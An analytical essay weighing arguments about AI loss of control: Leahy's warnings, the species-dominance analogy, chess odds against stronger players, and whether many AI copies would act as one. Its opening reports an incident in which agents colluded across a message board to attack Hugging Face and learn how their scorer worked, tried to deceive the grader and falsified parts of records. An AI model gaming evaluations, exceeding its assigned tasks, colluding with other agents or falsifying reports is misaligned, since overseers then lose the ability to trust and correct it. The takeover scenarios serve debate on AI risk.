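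The investigators disagree with Leahy about the motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already worked out which answers to submit, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

That correction barely weakens Leahy's wider argument. He says reinforcement learning produces "crazy sociopath optimizers" that care only about their reward, and agents that spend days trying to fool a grader are a fair example. The phrase doesn't fit everything they did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, although some of these thought the scorer would fail them anyway. METR's finding that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway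 is harder to reconcile with the tool view.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat the incident primarily as a security failure. They say known methods of control would have prevented it and companies should be liable for what their agents do. They report that security practitioners mostly blame missing precautions and don't see a new milestone in hacking. That view differs greatly from Leahy's comparison to elite government hackers.

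They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now consider the control of AI agents an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment. In 2025 they thought control needed no technical breakthroughs, so their view is now somewhat closer to Leahy's, though they are still cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

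Their optimism rests partly on what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour came to light while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, so society had time to react. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The disagreement matters because companies can repair their controls as they go if clumsy failures keep coming before dangerous ones, but not if agents learn to hide their failures first.

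### Can a powerful machine have a cockpit?

One reader of *The Compendium* objected that a small person can drive an enormous truck, and that runaway trucks are rare. The reader argued that power doesn't make a machine uncontrollable if it has a cockpit, and saw no reason why a powerful AI would lack one. The reader also pointed out that most armies could overthrow their governments but don't.

This is a good objection to any argument that infers loss of control from power alone. But a truck can't choose a route its driver has forbidden, and OpenAI's agents did something close to that. Armies are a better comparison, because soldiers can make choices. A general who wants a coup has to persuade thousands of people, any of whom might report the plot. But more than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined the message board within hours of its first message, and within three days hundreds were taking part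 in an attack.

Putting a person in charge of an AI also achieves little if that person can't control it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human control requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the first of these may be hard to secure. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, and there was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable themselves. People did keep control of the company's response, as OpenAI could still investigate, give outsiders the records and plan changes. This is different from controlling an agent, but the distinction is easy to miss. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that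 even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom establish first what control is.

Unreliable control doesn't by itself show that AI isn't a tool. A car with bad brakes is still a car, and the remedy is better brakes. But some of OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the system that was checking them, which bad brakes don't do. Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the remedy is better engineering, that engineering has to handle deception as well as ordinary faults, which makes AI an unusual kind of tool.

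"Adversary" is still too strong a word for these agents, because they were trying to pass a test, not to keep people from switching them off. For now, "badly made tool" describes them better. That would change if agents kept evading their operators after the operators had noticed and tried to stop them. Leahy's statement is best read as a prediction that superintelligence would do this successfully.

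## Does human power over other species show what godlike AI could do to us?

Leahy's main support for his prediction that a superintelligence would defeat attempts to stop it is what humans have done to other animals. Leahy and colleagues cite the Holocene extinction, the wave of species losses that humans have caused over roughly the past 12,000 years. Leahy and Alfour used the same comparison in March 2025 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, where the episode description calls it "intelligence domination". As an argument, it goes like this:

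1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Stronger entities control weaker ones.
3. Godlike AI would be to humans as humans are to other species.
4. So humans would lose control to godlike AI.

The conclusion concerns control only, and getting from there to extinction takes another step.

### Did intelligence put humans on top?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks individual brainpower doesn't explain much of human success. In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful*, DeLong quotes his remark that humans are "not so impressive" compared with other apes in problem-solving tests. Humans depend on cooked food, but nobody is born knowing how to make a fire. We learn such skills from other people, who learned them from their elders.

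Leahy can accept this, since he credits human success to memes. He expects AI to inherit them through its training data, and its size isn't limited by a skull. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith says that AI systems could also form groups and invent technology. So if culture and cooperation gave humans their power, AI could have both.

But training data contains only part of what makes culture powerful. A model could read every book about command and still have no one who obeys it. Laws, bank accounts and armies work because people accept instructions from some people and not from others, which is close to Patel's point about authority and trust. AI also runs on chips and electricity that humans control. Early human hunters didn't need their prey's cooperation to get weapons, whereas an AI would have to get most of its resources from us.

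### Do the strong always control the weak?

*The Compendium* supports the second premise by arguing that the weak can fight back only to the extent that the strong aren't really that powerful. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* appeals to human history, in which a smarter and better organised newcomer "typically rebuilds the environment to suit its own ends".

The premise has obvious counterexamples. The United States had a far larger economy and arsenal than North Vietnam and still lost the war. A defender of the premise can reply that America wasn't powerful in the way that mattered, because it wasn't willing to make the sacrifices needed to win. But if "powerful" means "able to prevail", the premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict who will prevail. One reader who defended it online called it "a constant" and told anyone who saw an exception that their eyes were probably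 betraying them, which means no evidence could count against the premise as that reader held it.

The claim that the stronger side wins is more useful if strength is measured independently of who wins, for example by intelligence or technology. The claim then describes a tendency, with exceptions that matter less as the gap in strength grows. For example, rats have survived centuries of attempts to get rid of them, but they haven't stopped people from building cities.

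Species can also relate in other ways. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* discusses a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which sparrows plan to raise an owl as their servant. The fable may describe our situation well, but so might mutualism, in which each species provides something the other values. Mutualism would protect us only if we kept providing something a godlike AI couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Horses had a good arrangement of this kind with humans until engines became cheaper. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

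Humans also have institutions, which other animals lack. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that society should build checks and balances around AI instead of trying to subdue it by force. Institutions let weak people control strong ones. An elderly judge can send a heavyweight boxer to prison, but only because the judge can call on police who are collectively stronger than the boxer. Enforcing rules on godlike AI would probably require the help of other AI systems, which people would need to be able to trust.

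### What is it worth that humans build AI?

Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. AI developers choose the training data, decide which behaviour to reward and can discard a model that turns out badly. The history of chimps and humans therefore can't show what happens when the weaker party shapes the stronger one.

Some sceptics prefer to compare AI with dogs. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports this argument and answers it with a sarcastic reminder that well-raised dogs and humans have sometimes turned dangerous. The comparison is also weak because dog breeders could overpower their animals and, over thousands of years, get rid of the ones that bit. AI developers have this advantage with today's models, but they would lose it with a godlike one.

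Carlsmith also warns that some influence over a system may not be enough to get the desired outcome. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented contraception. Conitzer imagines a more successful design, in which humans love ants. Their devotion is real but covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. They spear an anteater with deep satisfaction and little thought for their own safety, but when the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, they don't know what to do, or whether they should do anything.

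So building AI helps humans a lot if developers can control what goals it ends up with, and very little otherwise. It also has one other advantage. As a reader of *The Compendium* pointed out, humans didn't inherit their laws and traditions from a civilisation of stray cats. AI systems, by contrast, learn from human writing and start out inside human institutions, which might preserve some place for us even after we had lost most of our power.

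### What are the odds against a stronger player?

Leahy and his co-authors use chess to show how hopeless it is to fight a much more capable opponent. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results through this formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(difference/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. A player rated 1200 is 1,300 rating points below a grandmaster rated 2500, so the odds are 10^(1300/400), or about 1,778 to one. The weaker player can expect to score one point in roughly 1,800 games.

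An early version of *The Compendium*, as quoted by a reader, put the odds against beating the grandmaster at a million to one. That is too high by a factor of more than 500, since the Elo formula gives one chance in 1,800. The chance falls to one in a million only against a chess engine rated 3600, which is 2,400 points above the player. The mistake doesn't damage the argument much, because few people would bet their lives on those odds either.

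A better objection is that both players in an ordinary chess game start with the same pieces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all of them. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much this matters by playing Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, after removing some of its pieces. titotal's rating is about 1100, so the formula gives odds of 1.3 million to one against titotal in an even game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports results for versions of another engine, Leela, designed to play with missing pieces.

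| Engine | Missing | Human opponents | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Queen | titotal | Lost 1 game in 10 |
| Stockfish | Two bishops | titotal | Won about half |
| Stockfish | Rook | titotal | Won about 2% |
| Leela | Rook | Club players and masters, average 2166, long games | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Leela | Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714, mostly three-minute games | 9 wins, 11 draws, 39 losses |

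titotal beat Stockfish without its queen by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. A queen's advantage is 39 points of material against 30, but after both sides have traded off their bishops and knights it is 27 against 18, and the engine has fewer ways to set traps. titotal concludes that no amount of intelligence can overcome a large enough disadvantage in resources. A rogue AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity.

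The Leela results make this much less reassuring. According to Leela Chess Zero, a human needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, usually rated about 2400, to break even in fast games against the version that plays without a queen. titotal, rated 1100, did far better than that against Stockfish. Both engines played without a queen, but Leela is much better at playing from behind. With a rook missing, Leela also performed about 600 points better in fast games than in long ones, so people would want any contest with AI to be slow.

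### Is the world enough like chess?

In chess, both players can see the whole board and know that they are playing. A reader replied to titotal that a hostile AI wouldn't announce itself while it was weak. Leahy made a similar prediction in his 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute. He said the rise of AGI would look mostly confusing, with strange events in politics and markets that nobody could piece together until it was too late. Humanity might then lose its initial advantage before noticing that it was in a conflict.

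That moment doesn't seem to have come. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to this year's International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, among other things.

Skill at chess also doesn't transfer to everything else. *The Bullseye Framework* gives the example of Bobby Fischer, whose wild conspiracy theories had no effect on his chess. An AI with uneven abilities could likewise be bad at conquering the world, which it has never practised. But companies have commercial reasons to train AI in strategic planning and persuasion, skills that would also help it take power.

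Even within one game, a superhuman player can have a weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting one that another program had found. This is somewhat reassuring, but Pelrine could lose as many practice games as he liked while learning the trick, and people facing a godlike AI might not have that chance.

Another objection, from a reader of *The Compendium* who posts as Meme Machine, is that chess is perfectly predictable, whereas the real world is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast. If the error doubles every day, instruments that are 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Instruments that are a million times more precise extend it by only about twenty. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) similarly argues that prediction depends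 on the quality of the data as well as the intelligence of the predictor.

This limits what any AI could do, and it counts against the idea of a flawless plan for taking over the world. But chaos limits humans as well, and an agent can often steer events without forecasting far ahead. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next month's wind by adjusting the sails when it changes. Leela wins many of its games by keeping the board so complicated that its human opponent eventually overlooks something. Chaos would occasionally let the weaker side win, but otherwise it may well favour whichever side reacts faster.

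### Would many AIs act as one?

Meme Machine also compared AI to armies, which mostly leave their governments in place even though nobody can read or edit generals' minds the way developers can, to some extent, with AI. Another reader replied that American generals can't coordinate a coup because their subordinates would report them.

A third reader asked why this wouldn't protect us from AI too. People who talk about "the AI" seizing power may be treating a billion copies of a future model as a single agent, but the copies would have to organise a revolt and keep it secret, as human plotters do. Others answered that copies of one model would probably share the same values, and that developers can give millions of them the same new training at once.

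Suppose a plot needs 1,000 participants, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the participants are instead copies that all decide the same way, that chance is 99%.

Real copies would fall between these cases, because they would have different tasks and see different information. In the Hugging Face incident, only some of the agents joined the attack, so they didn't act as one, but the others didn't prevent it. Similarity also helps people, because testing one copy reveals a lot about the others, as long as it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

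The programmer George Hotz hopes to use the differences between AIs to stop any one system from dominating. He told Leahy in a 2023 debate, summarised in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Can We Develop Truly Beneficial AI?*, that distributing AI widely would achieve this. In his version of the species analogy, the danger is a "chicken man" who owns all the chickens, meaning a person or small group with a monopoly on AI. Hotz wants an AI on his own side so that he doesn't become one of the chickens.

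Leahy replied that AI could ignore or harm people unless somebody first solved alignment. His argument is stronger. Hotz's plan would help against a human monopolist, but it assumes that each AI stays loyal to its owner, which is the point in dispute. If the AIs are not loyal, competition among them need not protect people, just as competition among farmers does not protect chickens.

The reader who doubted that AIs would revolt together still expected them to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, perhaps lawfully. Human influence could then decline "quite far" without a coup. Another reader thought that even a peaceful arrangement would be fragile once human labour had lost its value, because AI companies would want people's land and resources more than their work. English landlords similarly chose land over labour when they enclosed common fields.

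### Would losing control mean extinction?

One reader complained that *The Compendium* contains no detailed argument that godlike AI would cause extinction. The reader found only a comparison with a smarter species, and didn't consider that a detailed argument. The authors replied that several people had told them the same thing, technical readers much more often than others, and that they were working on better arguments.

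The complaint is fair, because human dominance has had very different results for different animals. Another reader noted that people have also created nature reserves and are trying to bring back the mammoth. By 1987 only 27 California condors were left, all in captivity. Biologists bred them and released their descendants, and there are now several hundred, though the condors had no control over either their decline or their rescue.

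Some humans cared about condors and had the means to act on it, and that made the difference. A third reader asked why an AI whose values differed only slightly from ours should do more harm as it became more powerful. The species analogy explains this only for an AI that is indifferent to us. People can clear far more land with bulldozers than with axes, so the animals living there do worse as indifferent humans gain power. If an AI cared about us even a little, more power could instead make it easier for the AI to keep us alive, though perhaps on terms we would not have chosen.
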